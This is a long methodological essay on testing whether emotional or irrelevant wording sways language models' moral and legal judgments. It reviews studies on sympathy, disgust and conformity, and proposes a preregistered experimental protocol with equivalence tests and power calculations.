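Reasoning should help with an unrelated passage if the model uses it to check whether the passage is relevant. A 4-billion-parameter model may rarely do this, so the test on Qwen3 4B is weak evidence about what a much stronger reasoning model would do with the same text.

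### A sympathetic defendant on appeal

The law often specifies what a judge must ignore, so court cases can test whether irrelevant details affect a model's decisions and compare the model with human judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal against a war crimes conviction. The defendant either deeply regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. His later character was irrelevant to the appeal, which depended on a legal question about aiding and abetting. The experiment also varied whether an earlier decision supported the conviction.

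Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 25 times on each of the four combinations. In their regression, the human judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unsympathetic defendant's conviction than the sympathetic defendant's. GPT-4o was 6 points less likely to uphold the unsympathetic defendant's, but this difference was not statistically significant. When the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time.

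The human figure is uncertain, with an interval from 8 to 61 points, because each combination had only about eight judges. The 100 runs of GPT-4o show only how consistently one model decides one case, so they are not equivalent to 100 judges.

Later models do not all behave like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with six others, each at two settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Two of the models had to work from summaries of the longest documents, as GPT-4o had, and sympathy did not affect their decisions. The other four read everything, and sympathy had an effect in four of their eight runs:

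| Model | Less random setting | More random setting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Favoured the sympathetic defendant | Favoured the sympathetic defendant |
| GPT-4.1 | No effect | Favoured the sympathetic defendant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Favoured the unsympathetic defendant | No effect |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No effect | No effect |

Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had removed the subtle details that made a defendant sympathetic. But they also say that those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. The models themselves may differ. Reasoning does not explain the pattern either, since they classify both Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3 Pro as reasoning models.

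When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, it still treated the two defendants alike, but it stopped following precedent. Its replies mentioned the defendant's efforts at reconciliation and then dismissed them. Sympathy did affect its answer when they asked it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar, so the effect of sympathy depended partly on the role GPT-4o was given.

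### A defendant who speaks to the jury

A defendant's words can properly matter to jurors, who decide questions of fact and credibility. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models act as jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. Each model played 12 jurors with different political views and gave verdicts with and without a defendant's statement of about 15 sentences. A lawyer scored the severity of each possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

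The statements made verdicts harsher on average in 15 of the 20 models. The table covers four groups of related models, with the smaller or lighter model first. A positive change means a harsher verdict.

| Model | Verdicts that changed | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | +0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | +0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | +0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | +0.23 |
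| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | -0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | +0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25% | +0.30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27% | +0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | -0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | +0.05 |

The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini models changed their verdicts less often than the smaller ones, but the larger DeepSeek model did not. Claude Opus 4.6 became harsher than the smaller Claude models did. GPT-4o Mini, a much older and weaker model, changed its verdict about as rarely as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate of change is not a reliable sign of capability.

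These changes can't be attributed to emotion alone. The statements appeal for sympathy and express remorse, but they also make legal arguments and add facts. In one case, a woman accused of killing her partner says that he came at her with a bottle. The prompt also included an instruction for the jurors to "especially consider" the statement, which Wu removed when there was no statement. A calm statement making the same claims would have been a better comparison.

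Wu had each statement rated from 1 to 5 for emotional force. More emotional statements tended to be followed by milder verdicts in a modest majority of models, but by harsher ones in others, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Jurors whose politics matched the defendant's background were more consistently lenient after the statement. These are only associations, since the emotional statements may also have contained better or worse arguments.

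Twelve people without legal training also judged 25 of the cases. They changed 30% of their verdicts after hearing from the defendant, more than 15 of the 20 models did on the same cases, though the comparison is rough. They too became harsher on average (+0.29), and some said they took remorse as a sign of guilt.

Wu's experiment includes the newest models in these studies, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since. The comparisons that isolate irrelevant emotional text used even older models, of which GPT-4.1 was the most capable. They don't show whether the best models of late 2026 would also judge Nora more harshly after the passage about the drain.

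### Steady or indifferent

Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1's small shifts reflect robustness or insensitivity to cues that matter. A model that never changed its verdict would pass every test of irrelevant wording, even if it overlooked everything a person said about their feelings. Their averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because remorse may deserve some weight in a verdict, while a passing mood usually doesn't.

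Suppose two models both give "wrong" a probability of 0.40 in Nora's case, with or without the drain. If she says she regrets keeping the money, the first model stays at 0.40 and the second drops to 0.30. A test that used only the drain would rate the two models equally, although many people would rather ask the second for advice.

Indifference to sympathy is disputed even in court, where it should be easiest to defend. GPT-4o ignored sympathy and followed the law more closely than the human judges did, but Posner and Saran doubt that this made it a better judge. Their main reason is that law students had decided the same appeal in much the same way, and few people think students judge better than professionals. That argument is weaker than it looks, because students could be worse judges overall and still be right to ignore sympathy for a defendant on a narrow point of law.

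## What the failed human replications imply for tests on models

Incidental disgust seemed to have a large effect on people's verdicts until researchers collected the unpublished experiments and repeated the published ones with more participants. Researchers testing language models can make the same mistakes that made the effect look large, and some are easier to make because running another experiment takes so little effort. But the failed replications are weak evidence about what a careful test on a model would find.

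### Unpublished experiments and unreported prompts

In Landy and Goodwin's meta-analysis, the published experiments suggested a small effect of disgust and the unpublished ones almost none. In tests on models, the equivalent of an unpublished experiment may be a prompt that a researcher tried for ten minutes and deleted. A researcher can write twenty versions in an afternoon and report only the one in which disgust makes the verdict harsher. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares this to p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

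In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) examined how much such choices can change a result by testing models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The test combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the true answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for handling extreme answers, giving 2,430 versions of one experiment. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1.

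A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring, and readers would take their agreement as a sign that the result is robust. Some of the spread in results must reflect real differences between models and questions, so the spread shows how much selective reporting could distort a result, but not how often researchers report selectively.

Even the rules software uses to classify answers can change a finding. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to divide points between two arbitrary groups. The model refused 24% of the time in one condition, but only about 2% when the prompt also gave it a personality. Bose's software at first counted the refusals as unreadable answers, because the model wrote them with curly apostrophes and the software searched for straight ones. A researcher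 who dropped the unreadable answers would have unknowingly compared two differently filtered samples.

Researchers can prevent most of this by fixing the prompts, models and scoring rules before the main test and reporting the results for all of them. In Vaccaro's template for preregistering model experiments, researchers also report how many prompts and models they tried while preparing the study and whether those trials influenced the hypothesis.

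### Exceptions found afterwards

Several human studies found that disgust affected moral judgments mainly in certain groups, such as conservatives or people attentive to their bodies, but later replications gave these group differences little support. The equivalent in model research is emotional wording that changes one model's judgments but not another's. If a study tests enough combinations of emotion and model, a few will look significant by chance, and researchers can easily explain them afterwards by the model's size, training data or safety training.

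The bitter-drink study never tested whether its effects on conservatives and liberals differed, and researchers could easily make the same mistake with models. In Shaw and colleagues' clear-cut cases, negative texts had a statistically significant effect on Qwen3 4B (3.4 percentage points) but not on Gemma 3 4B (2.3 points). The effects differ by only 1.1 points, which is no reason to think that Gemma is less affected by emotional text.

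The reverse mistake is to treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that models are alike. *When Algorithms Meet Ethics* (2026) reports a preregistered study in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave recommendations on 5,000 invented workplace cases. The effects of six kinds of framing did not differ significantly between the three models, and the paper suggests that these effects come from fundamental properties of the models' architecture. Showing that the effects are similar would require an equivalence test. Even if they are similar, the reason may be that the models learned from similar text, rather than their architecture.

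Exceptions are easier to check in models than in people. A researcher can look for them in half the cases, write down which emotion should affect which model, and test that prediction on the other half. Few human experiments had enough participants to split this way. The check works only if the researcher makes the prediction before anyone runs the second half.

### Disgust without other emotions for comparison

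Many experiments on people compared disgust with a neutral state, so they could not separate the effects of disgust from those of other unpleasant feelings. The experiments by Shaw and colleagues and by Tak and colleagues have the same limitation.

Landy and Goodwin point out that in everyday speech, "disgust" covers some of what psychologists call anger. People say a politician's lies disgust them even when they don't feel sick. A model has learned this everyday use, so an instruction to feel disgust may produce text typical of an angry person. That would bring back the moral disapproval that psychologists chose disgust to avoid.

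A better test would include frightening, sad and infuriating passages that are as unpleasant and intense as the disgusting ones. If all four kinds make verdicts equally harsh, the effect comes from negative text in general.

The researchers would also need a manipulation check, which *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) lists among the requirements for an experiment on a model. With people, the usual check is to ask how disgusted they feel. A model's answer to that question is just another response to the prompt, so it is weak evidence of whether the passage had the intended effect. Human readers can at least confirm that a passage is more disgusting than frightening. If the model's internal activations are accessible, researchers can also check whether the passage activates a representation of disgust more than one of fear.

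### Many answers, few passages

The bitter-drink experiment and its much larger replication both reused Wheatley and Haidt's six cases. The replication measured the effect on those six acts much more precisely, but it could not show whether other acts would give the same result.

With models, the imbalance can be far greater. Huang ran 1.35 million trials on twenty dilemmas, or 67,500 trials for each. Shaw and colleagues used many more cases but only ten negative texts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) relates this kind of problem to what psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers commit it when, for example, they want to draw conclusions about disgusting passages in general but treat the passages they used as the only ones that matter.

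Repeated answers do not solve the problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that answers from separate sessions may be independent draws from one model's range of possible answers, but they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. For an average shift over P passages with R runs each, the uncertainty is roughly:

standard error = √(passage variance / P + run variance / (P × R))

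Suppose the true shift has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across passages, and the runs for a single passage have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Passages | Runs of each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.2 points |

A hundred times as many runs barely reduces the standard error, while ten times as many passages cuts it by about two-thirds. A researcher who treated the 10,000 answers in the second row as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.22 points, about fourteen times too small. A one-point shift would then have a p-value below 0.00001, even though a different set of ten passages could easily move the average by several points in either direction.

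*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports simulations in which confidence intervals that ignored the choice of prompt and model became less trustworthy as the number of test items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the uncertainty they left out stayed the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty in a score. Asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of calls for more questions and more prompt wordings.

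Test items are not always the largest source of uncertainty. On a safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice of grading models accounted for the largest share of the uncertainty (44%), while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. A small pilot that varies every factor can show where extra material would help most.

The Norm Bank result looks reasonably strong even if each passage counts as only one observation. All ten negative passages raised the probability of "wrong". If the passages had no real effect, all ten would move it in the same direction only 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.5¹⁰). But they all came from the same database and went through the same rewriting, so they may share some feature other than their unpleasantness.

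Low variation between runs also distorts effect sizes. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had models answer the questions from published experiments at several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At the two lowest temperatures, twelve effects exceeded 4 standard deviations and the largest reached 21.6, while no effect in the human studies exceeded 2.

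### A participant that may know the experiment

The proposed explanation for the effect in people was that they mistake nausea for disapproval. Models don't feel nausea, so the failure to find the effect in people is not evidence that models lack it. Models could have learned their own bias from the way people write about disgust, or they could be reproducing the published effect because their training data describes it.

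Bose tested how much a model's behavior depends on knowing which experiment it is in. One task was based on Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which people matched lines by length after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. About a third went along with the group. Bose either described an ordinary group task to the models or told them they were taking part in a replication of Asch. Another version replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols.

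| Model | Lines, study not named | Lines, study named | Symbols, study not named | Symbols, study named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |

When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer anyway, so it had not misjudged the lines. It may have copied what participants in this experiment are famous for doing, or the phrase "Asch conformity experiment" may have worked as an instruction to conform. Giving the model the name of a different experiment would help separate these explanations, but Bose has not yet tried this.

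New materials do not always remove the problem. Bose also tested the framing effect, in which people prefer a certain outcome when a choice is about gains but gamble when it is about losses. When the study was not named, gpt-oss-120B's preference for the certain outcome differed by only 2 percentage points between gains and losses. When the study was named, the difference was 62 points in the textbook scenario and 79 in an invented one. Remembering the textbook answer cannot explain a larger effect in a scenario the model had never seen, though knowing the general pattern could. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the effect may not be larger in other invented scenarios.

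Models do not reproduce every famous effect. The same model never showed a meaningful sunk-cost effect, the well-known tendency to continue a failing project because one has already invested in it, even when Bose named the study. It is also unclear what a model would recall about disgust, since its training data may include the failed replications as well as the original claims.

These results make recall a more serious worry for Tak and colleagues than for Shaw and colleagues. Tak's team told models to feel disgust, which named the emotion, and included Wheatley and Haidt's famous cases. Shaw's team paired its passages with unfamiliar stories and used no psychological terms. Conformity and framing effects practically disappeared in Bose's unnamed versions, which suggests that such versions are the better way to test for a bias.

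Tests that use familiar cases can also miss an effect. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 published moral scenarios by altering a few words. They asked 374 people and several models to rate either the original or the reworded version from -4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The average rating shifted by 2.20 points in people, 1.18 in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.42 in GPT-4o-mini. When a campaign to release "wrongfully convicted" prisoners became one to release "rightfully convicted" prisoners, people's average rating fell from 2.6 to -1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81.

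The models may have given the verdict associated with the familiar wording. If so, a disgusting passage might not change a verdict on a famous case but could still change one on a new case. However, the study had no unpublished scenarios for comparison, so the models may instead have overlooked small changes, and all of the models are now old. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) offers similar evidence, since most of its models gave inconsistent answers to the trolley problem and an equivalent story about a crashing aeroplane.

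Published questionnaires carry the same risk. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four of them, including one about moral values. When told to aim for a particular score, GPT-5 missed it by 0.1 points on average, compared with about 2 for random answers. This shows that a model can produce a chosen result when asked, but not that it does so unprompted.

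Researchers can reduce the risk of recall by writing new cases and leaving out psychological terms. The bitter-drink replication asked participants to guess the hypothesis, and researchers could do the same with models. In a separate session, they could show each model the materials and ask what the study is testing and what result the model expects. If emotional wording shifts verdicts only in models that guess correctly, recall becomes a more likely explanation.

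### Effects that fail in people

Two projects have compared models with Many Labs 2, a large effort to repeat well-known psychology experiments. One, by Saynova and colleagues, used 14 of its studies, nine that had replicated in people and five that had not. The models seldom reproduced the effects that had failed in people, which suggests that they do not simply repeat published findings. But they also missed many of the effects that had replicated. At one setting, Llama 3 8B reproduced none of the failed effects and only half of the replicated ones. The researchers also counted a study as failed when a model's answers varied too little to calculate an effect, so a model could match a human null result just by always giving the same answer.

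Wong and Maier report very different pilot results in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*. Among studies that had failed to replicate in people, models matched the human outcome in 14.3% of cases when the researchers gave them varied personalities, and in none when they did not. The two teams define a match differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Saynova's team counts a strong effect in the opposite direction from the original as a failed replication, and therefore as agreement with people, whereas Wong and Maier required the same direction and the same significance.

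Neither project tested whether incidental disgust makes verdicts harsher, and their findings together don't let us reliably predict a model's result from a human one. Tak and colleagues found harsher verdicts after inducing disgust, but this effect may occur in models and barely in people.

### Models that change or disappear

A human replication recruits new people from a broadly similar population. If a model is open, researchers can test exactly the same one again, and it will have no memory of the first experiment. Vaccaro recommends recording the exact model file and any compression applied to it. The results may still differ slightly. Messing cites evidence that differences in computing infrastructure can change a model's accuracy even when its answers should be the same every time.

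Closed models are harder to retest than open ones because companies withdraw them and, Lin warns, update them without notice, as may have happened with GPT-4o in the trolley problem. A newer version is a different subject, so the original finding may still have been correct even if the newer version shows no effect. Saving every prompt and raw answer lets others check the analysis, but they can't try new passages on a model that has been withdrawn. Including at least one open model keeps part of the experiment repeatable.

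### What preregistration can and cannot fix

The economist John Horton and two colleagues question the value of preregistration for model experiments. When a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can search through far more versions of an experiment. Sharing the code doesn't solve this, because others can repeat the reported version but can't see the ones the researchers abandoned.

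Preregistration is weaker when pilots are easy to run. Researchers register a human study before its data exist, but with a model that is already available, they can run the entire experiment, keep the version that worked and register it the next day. Asking them to disclose their pilots helps honest researchers keep track of what they tried, but it cannot stop someone from lying.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering a study and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this with 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. In one task, the models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, though presumably none were. In the other, they read food diaries from two days and said which day had fewer calories, which should be the second day half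 the time.

A combination counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. In the first task, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 in the second. Six of seven hacks failed on the first model released after the team registered its own study.

The second result, that 73% of hacks failed to repeat on the next model, is close to what chance would produce. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs of diaries would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so about 69% of purely lucky hacks would fail to repeat. The protocol is still useful, because lucky results are a large part of the problem. But the test gives little evidence about prompts that really do push models towards an answer, and such prompts may work on the next model too.

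Waiting to repeat a test on a new model is practical, since the median wait in the study was 10.3 days. Such a repeat suits claims about language models in general better than claims about one model. If disgust makes GPT-4.1 harsher but doesn't affect the next model, the first result may have been chance, or the two models may differ. Thomas and colleagues found that the next model detected genuine effects about as often as a second test of the same model. But those effects were in the food diaries, where any competent model could find them, whereas an emotional bias would be in the model itself.

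Preregistration also does not fix a poor comparison. *When Algorithms Meet Ethics* found that describing an outcome as more severe made models 11.3 percentage points less likely to endorse a proposal. Preregistration makes it less likely that this figure came from selective analysis, but severity is a good reason to be cautious, so the result is not clear evidence of bias. Researchers could also preregister a study of ten unpleasant passages with no frightening or sad ones for comparison, follow the plan perfectly, and still learn nothing specific about disgust.

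In tests of emotional wording, using new passages could give some of the same protection against tuning as using a new model. One team could register the prompt, the models and the analysis, and a second team could then write the passages without seeing any results. The first team could run any number of pilots beforehand, but it could not tune the prompt to passages that had not been written yet.

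## A preregistered test that could separate the explanations

None of the experiments on models described so far combines all of these safeguards. The protocol proposed below would, but nobody has run it yet. In the first of its two blocks, the researchers place unrelated passages before a case, like the one about the flooded drain. In the second, they put the emotional wording into the description of the act, after independent raters have checked that the facts stay the same.

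*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) used parts of this design. It gave eight models medical, financial and educational decisions that followed fixed rules. In one case, a mortgage applicant had a credit score of 672, below the required 680. The models read the case with either a story of hardship or a neutral passage of nearly the same length, about a botanical garden, for example. In a third version, the score rose to 700, which should have changed the decision. The emotional stories made almost no difference to approval rates (h = 0.003, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small), and the effect stayed negligible when the prompt no longer told the models to ignore the stories.

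This is good evidence that a clear rule can keep emotional wording from affecting a decision, although it comes from only nine basic scenarios. It is much weaker for moral verdicts, because there is no threshold for deciding how wrong it is to keep 80 euros. Three features of the study are worth copying: the neutral text of matched length, the changed fact that shows whether a model responds to anything, and the limits Chun and Elkins set beforehand for a negligible effect.

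### Block one: unrelated passages

The researchers need 100 passages of each of four kinds: neutral, disgusting, sad and pleasant. The bus and the flooded drain outside the station could serve as a neutral and a disgusting passage. These two would complete the set:

| Kind | Passage |
|---|---|
| Sad | You are waiting outside a station. An old man sits on a bench with a dog's lead folded in his lap. There is no dog. The sight makes your throat tighten. |
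| Pleasant | You are waiting outside a station. The rain has stopped, and a smell of warm bread drifts over from the bakery on the corner. The sun on your face makes you smile. |

The four passages are within 10% of one another in length, and nobody in them behaves badly. Each passage leads into the case with the words "Later, you read about Nora". The researchers put the passage in the user's message, not in the system prompt.

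Human readers rate every passage from 1 to 7 for disgust, sadness, anger and fear, and also for unpleasantness and intensity. A disgusting passage stays in the set only if readers rate it at least two points higher for disgust than for any other emotion, and the same rule applies to sadness in the sad passages. Each disgusting passage must also be paired with a sad one rated within half a point of it for both unpleasantness and intensity. The writers will probably have to discard many drafts, since sad scenes tend to be less intense than disgusting ones. The database that Shaw and colleagues used has scores for unpleasantness and intensity but not for particular emotions, so the pairs cannot be taken directly from it.

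The passages come before 400 newly written acts, 100 of each kind:

| Kind of act | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | Omar sees a passenger running for his bus and shuts the door on her arm. |
| Fairness | Nora keeps the 80 euros from a wallet she found. |
| Purity | Lena rinses her muddy boots in the font of an empty church. |
| Neutral | Ivan takes the 8.15 train instead of the 8.30. |

The model judges each act once without a passage and once after a passage of each kind. Software pairs passages with acts so that every passage comes before one harmful, one unfair, one impure and one neutral act. The 300 wrongful acts test the amplification hypothesis, and the neutral acts test the moralization hypothesis.

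The wrongful acts should be moderately wrong, with plainly worded versions rated between 3 and 5 out of 7 in a pilot. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found that close cases are easier to shift. Twelve models answered yes/no questions about code, online comments and meals after conversations in which the earlier answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier answers shifted the next one in the same direction. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model's answer had already varied (d = -0.36) as on items where it had not (d = -0.15).

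Temkit's main result is also a reason to ask every question in a new session. Five earlier answers shifted the next verdict as much as fifty did, so even a short run of cases in one conversation could bias the later verdicts.

### Block two: different wording, same facts

Each of the 300 wrongful acts also gets three descriptions:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nora finds a wallet on a train. She keeps the 80 euros in it and posts the wallet back to its owner. |
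| Vivid | Nora finds a red leather wallet on a train, wedged beside a window seat. She keeps the four crisp 20-euro notes in it and posts the wallet back to its owner. |
| Disgust-laden | Nora finds a wallet, sticky with old food, on a train. She keeps the 80 euros in it, which smell of sour milk, and posts the wallet back to its owner. |

The vivid version has the same function as the neutral passage in block one. It controls for the effect of extra detail.

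To check that the versions of each act describe the same facts, one group of raters reads a single version of each act and lists who did what, with what intention and with what result. Five other raters compare the lists without seeing the original wording. A set of descriptions stays in the study only if at least four of the five find no difference in the action, the intention or the outcome. The first group should not rate how serious the act is, because disgusting words might make it seem worse to them, which is the effect the study is meant to measure in models.

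Raters may disagree more than the researchers expect. When five paid annotators sorted Temkit's test items into clear and ambiguous cases, their agreement was 0.69 for meals but only 0.28 for computer code, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The registered plan therefore has to include the rule for dropping a set. Purity acts will probably lose the most sets, since disgusting details are often part of what happened.

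A fourth description changes a relevant fact. For example, Nora keeps the money and throws away the wallet with the owner's passport inside. If a model doesn't judge this more harshly, it is not responding to the facts, and we could conclude very little from its steadiness under emotional wording.

Finally, the model takes the side-by-side test, rating the plain, vivid and disgust-laden versions together with a list of the facts in each.

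### Questions, checks and settings

The model answers two questions about each act, in separate sessions. One asks how wrong the act was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), and the other asks how acceptable it was, on a scale of the same length. Each question appears once with the scale printed from 1 to 7 and once from 7 to 1. After averaging over the two printed orders, the researchers combine the answers:

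harshness = ½ × (wrongness + 8 − acceptability)

If the model rates Nora's act 5 for wrongness and 4 for acceptability, the score is 4.5. A passage that only pushes the model towards higher numbers raises both ratings equally, so the score doesn't change.

The researchers also put the same passages before 300 descriptions with no moral content, such as a hotel room with a double bed, a desk and a view of a car park. The model rates how good and how bad each one is, and they calculate a badness score in the same way. An equal effect on both scores would point to expression leakage.

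The manipulation check runs in a separate session so that asking about emotions cannot influence the verdicts. The model reads each passage alone and chooses the emotion that the passage would most probably cause in a reader. For open models, the researchers also check the activations. In another session, they ask the model to guess the hypothesis.

The registered plan lists the exact version of each model, its temperature, its reasoning setting, the full prompts and the dates of the test. Huang treats the version and the date as part of the system being measured. Temkit could not fix the exact version of two Claude models, because their names carried no date and could later refer to an updated model. All the conditions should therefore run in a random order over the same few days, so that an unannounced update would affect disgusting and neutral passages about equally. Lin adds that some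 research software stores a model's answer and returns it when it gets the same prompt again, so researchers need to switch this off before measuring how much answers vary.

One more run of the cases without a passage gives the noise floor. In total, each model gives about 22,000 answers.

Because the materials need so much piloting, registration works best in two stages, as Lin recommends. The researchers first register how they will develop and check the materials. After the checks are complete, but before collecting data for the main test, they add the final prompts, sample sizes and analysis.

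### Acts and passages as random effects

To avoid the fixed-effect fallacy, the researchers use a mixed model, which estimates several sources of variation at once:

harshness = average for the kind of passage + act + act's own response to that kind of passage + passage + remaining noise

The first term is a fixed effect, a quantity the researchers want to know for its own sake. The others are random effects, which means the statistical model treats the acts and passages as samples from larger collections. It estimates how much the acts and passages differ and widens the confidence interval accordingly.

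*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* distinguishes factors that are crossed with the conditions from those that are nested within them. Acts are crossed here because the same act appears with every kind of passage, so differences in wrongness between acts cancel out. Passages are nested because each belongs to only one kind, so differences between them don't cancel out, and a few unusually powerful disgusting passages could produce an apparent effect of disgust.

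*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) shows that ignoring variation among stimuli can seriously bias the results. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that most researchers would distrust a brain-scanning study that compared five very different people with five others, but many accept equally few stimuli. Shaw and colleagues treated both scenarios and passages as random effects, so their p-values already account for differences among the ten texts of each kind.

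The primary contrast is the average harshness of judgments about the 300 wrongful acts after disgusting passages, minus the average after neutral ones. Whether the study has found an effect of disgusting text depends only on this contrast.

### When an effect is too small to matter

To show that an effect is negligible, and not merely undetected, the researchers need an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, which consists of two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out an effect at or above the upper limit, and the other tests whether they rule out an effect at or below the lower limit. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits.

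This protocol sets the limits at 0.2 points in either direction on the seven-point scale. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking for the smallest difference that would still support the theory. Landy and Goodwin's estimate for people was 0.11 standard deviations, or 0.18 points if people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. An effect within the limits would therefore be about as small as the one that remains plausible in people. A shift of 0.2 is equivalent to one rating in five changing by a point. Lakens uses a looser limit of 0.384 points in an example that also involves moral judgments on a seven-point scale.

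Other researchers might prefer a different margin, but they should choose it before seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins calculated from the data, so it describes them as bounds on the effects the study can exclude, not as proof of equivalence.

Combining the equivalence test with an ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes. The figures in this table are invented.

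| Disgusting minus neutral | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.47 | Disgusting text makes verdicts harsher |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | -0.08 to 0.12 | -0.10 to 0.14 | Any effect is negligible |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.17 | 0.02 to 0.18 | There is an effect, but it is negligible |
| 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.21 | -0.01 to 0.23 | Inconclusive |

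The third outcome is more likely with models than with people, because researchers can collect enough answers to detect very small effects.

### How many acts

The number of acts needed depends on how much the shift varies from one act to the next. Across their models, Saim and Jiang report standard deviations of this shift from 0.79 points (GPT-5.1) to 2.29 (Llama-3.1-8B) for negative emotions. They added stated feelings, not unrelated passages, so these figures are only a starting point until a pilot provides better ones.

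To have an 80% chance of detecting a given average shift, the researchers need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × spread² / shift²

This is the formula for experiments on people, but it omits the initial factor of 2 because the same acts appear in both conditions. With a spread of 0.79 and a shift of 0.1, it gives 7.84 × 0.624 / 0.01, or about 490 acts. With a spread of 2.29 and the same shift, it gives about 4,100.

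For an 80% chance of showing that an effect is negligible when its true size is zero, Lakens's formula for paired data becomes:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × spread² / margin²

The value 1.645 is the threshold for a one-sided test. The second value is larger than 0.84 because chance could push the estimate past either limit. With a spread of 0.79 and a margin of 0.2, the study needs about 134 acts.

| Spread of the shifts | Acts to detect 0.1 | Acts to detect 0.2 | Acts to show the effect is within ±0.2 |
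|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 490 | 123 | 134 |
| 2.29 | 4,100 | 1,030 | 1,120 |

A steady model therefore needs only about an eighth as many acts as an erratic one.

### Why more acts are not enough

These calculations ignore differences between passages, which turn out to be the main limit on block one. With P passages of each kind and n acts, the standard error of the primary contrast is roughly:

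standard error = √(2 × passage variance / P + spread² / n)

Suppose the average effects of individual passages have a standard deviation of 0.3 points within each kind. With 10 passages of each kind, the first term is 2 × 0.09 / 10 = 0.018. Even with infinitely many acts, which would reduce the second term to zero, the standard error would still be √0.018, or about 0.13 points.

The next table uses the smaller spread of 0.79. The last column shows the smallest effect a study has an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 times the standard error.

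| Passages of each kind | Acts | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 0.142 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 0.135 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 300 | 0.090 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 300 | 0.062 | 0.17 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.10 |

With 10 passages, adding 3,700 acts hardly improves the study. If the true effect were 0.1, the chance of detecting it would never exceed about 12%. The study also could never show that an effect is negligible, because the 90% interval would extend at least 0.22 points either side of the estimate. Even if the estimate were zero, the interval would extend past the 0.2 margin.

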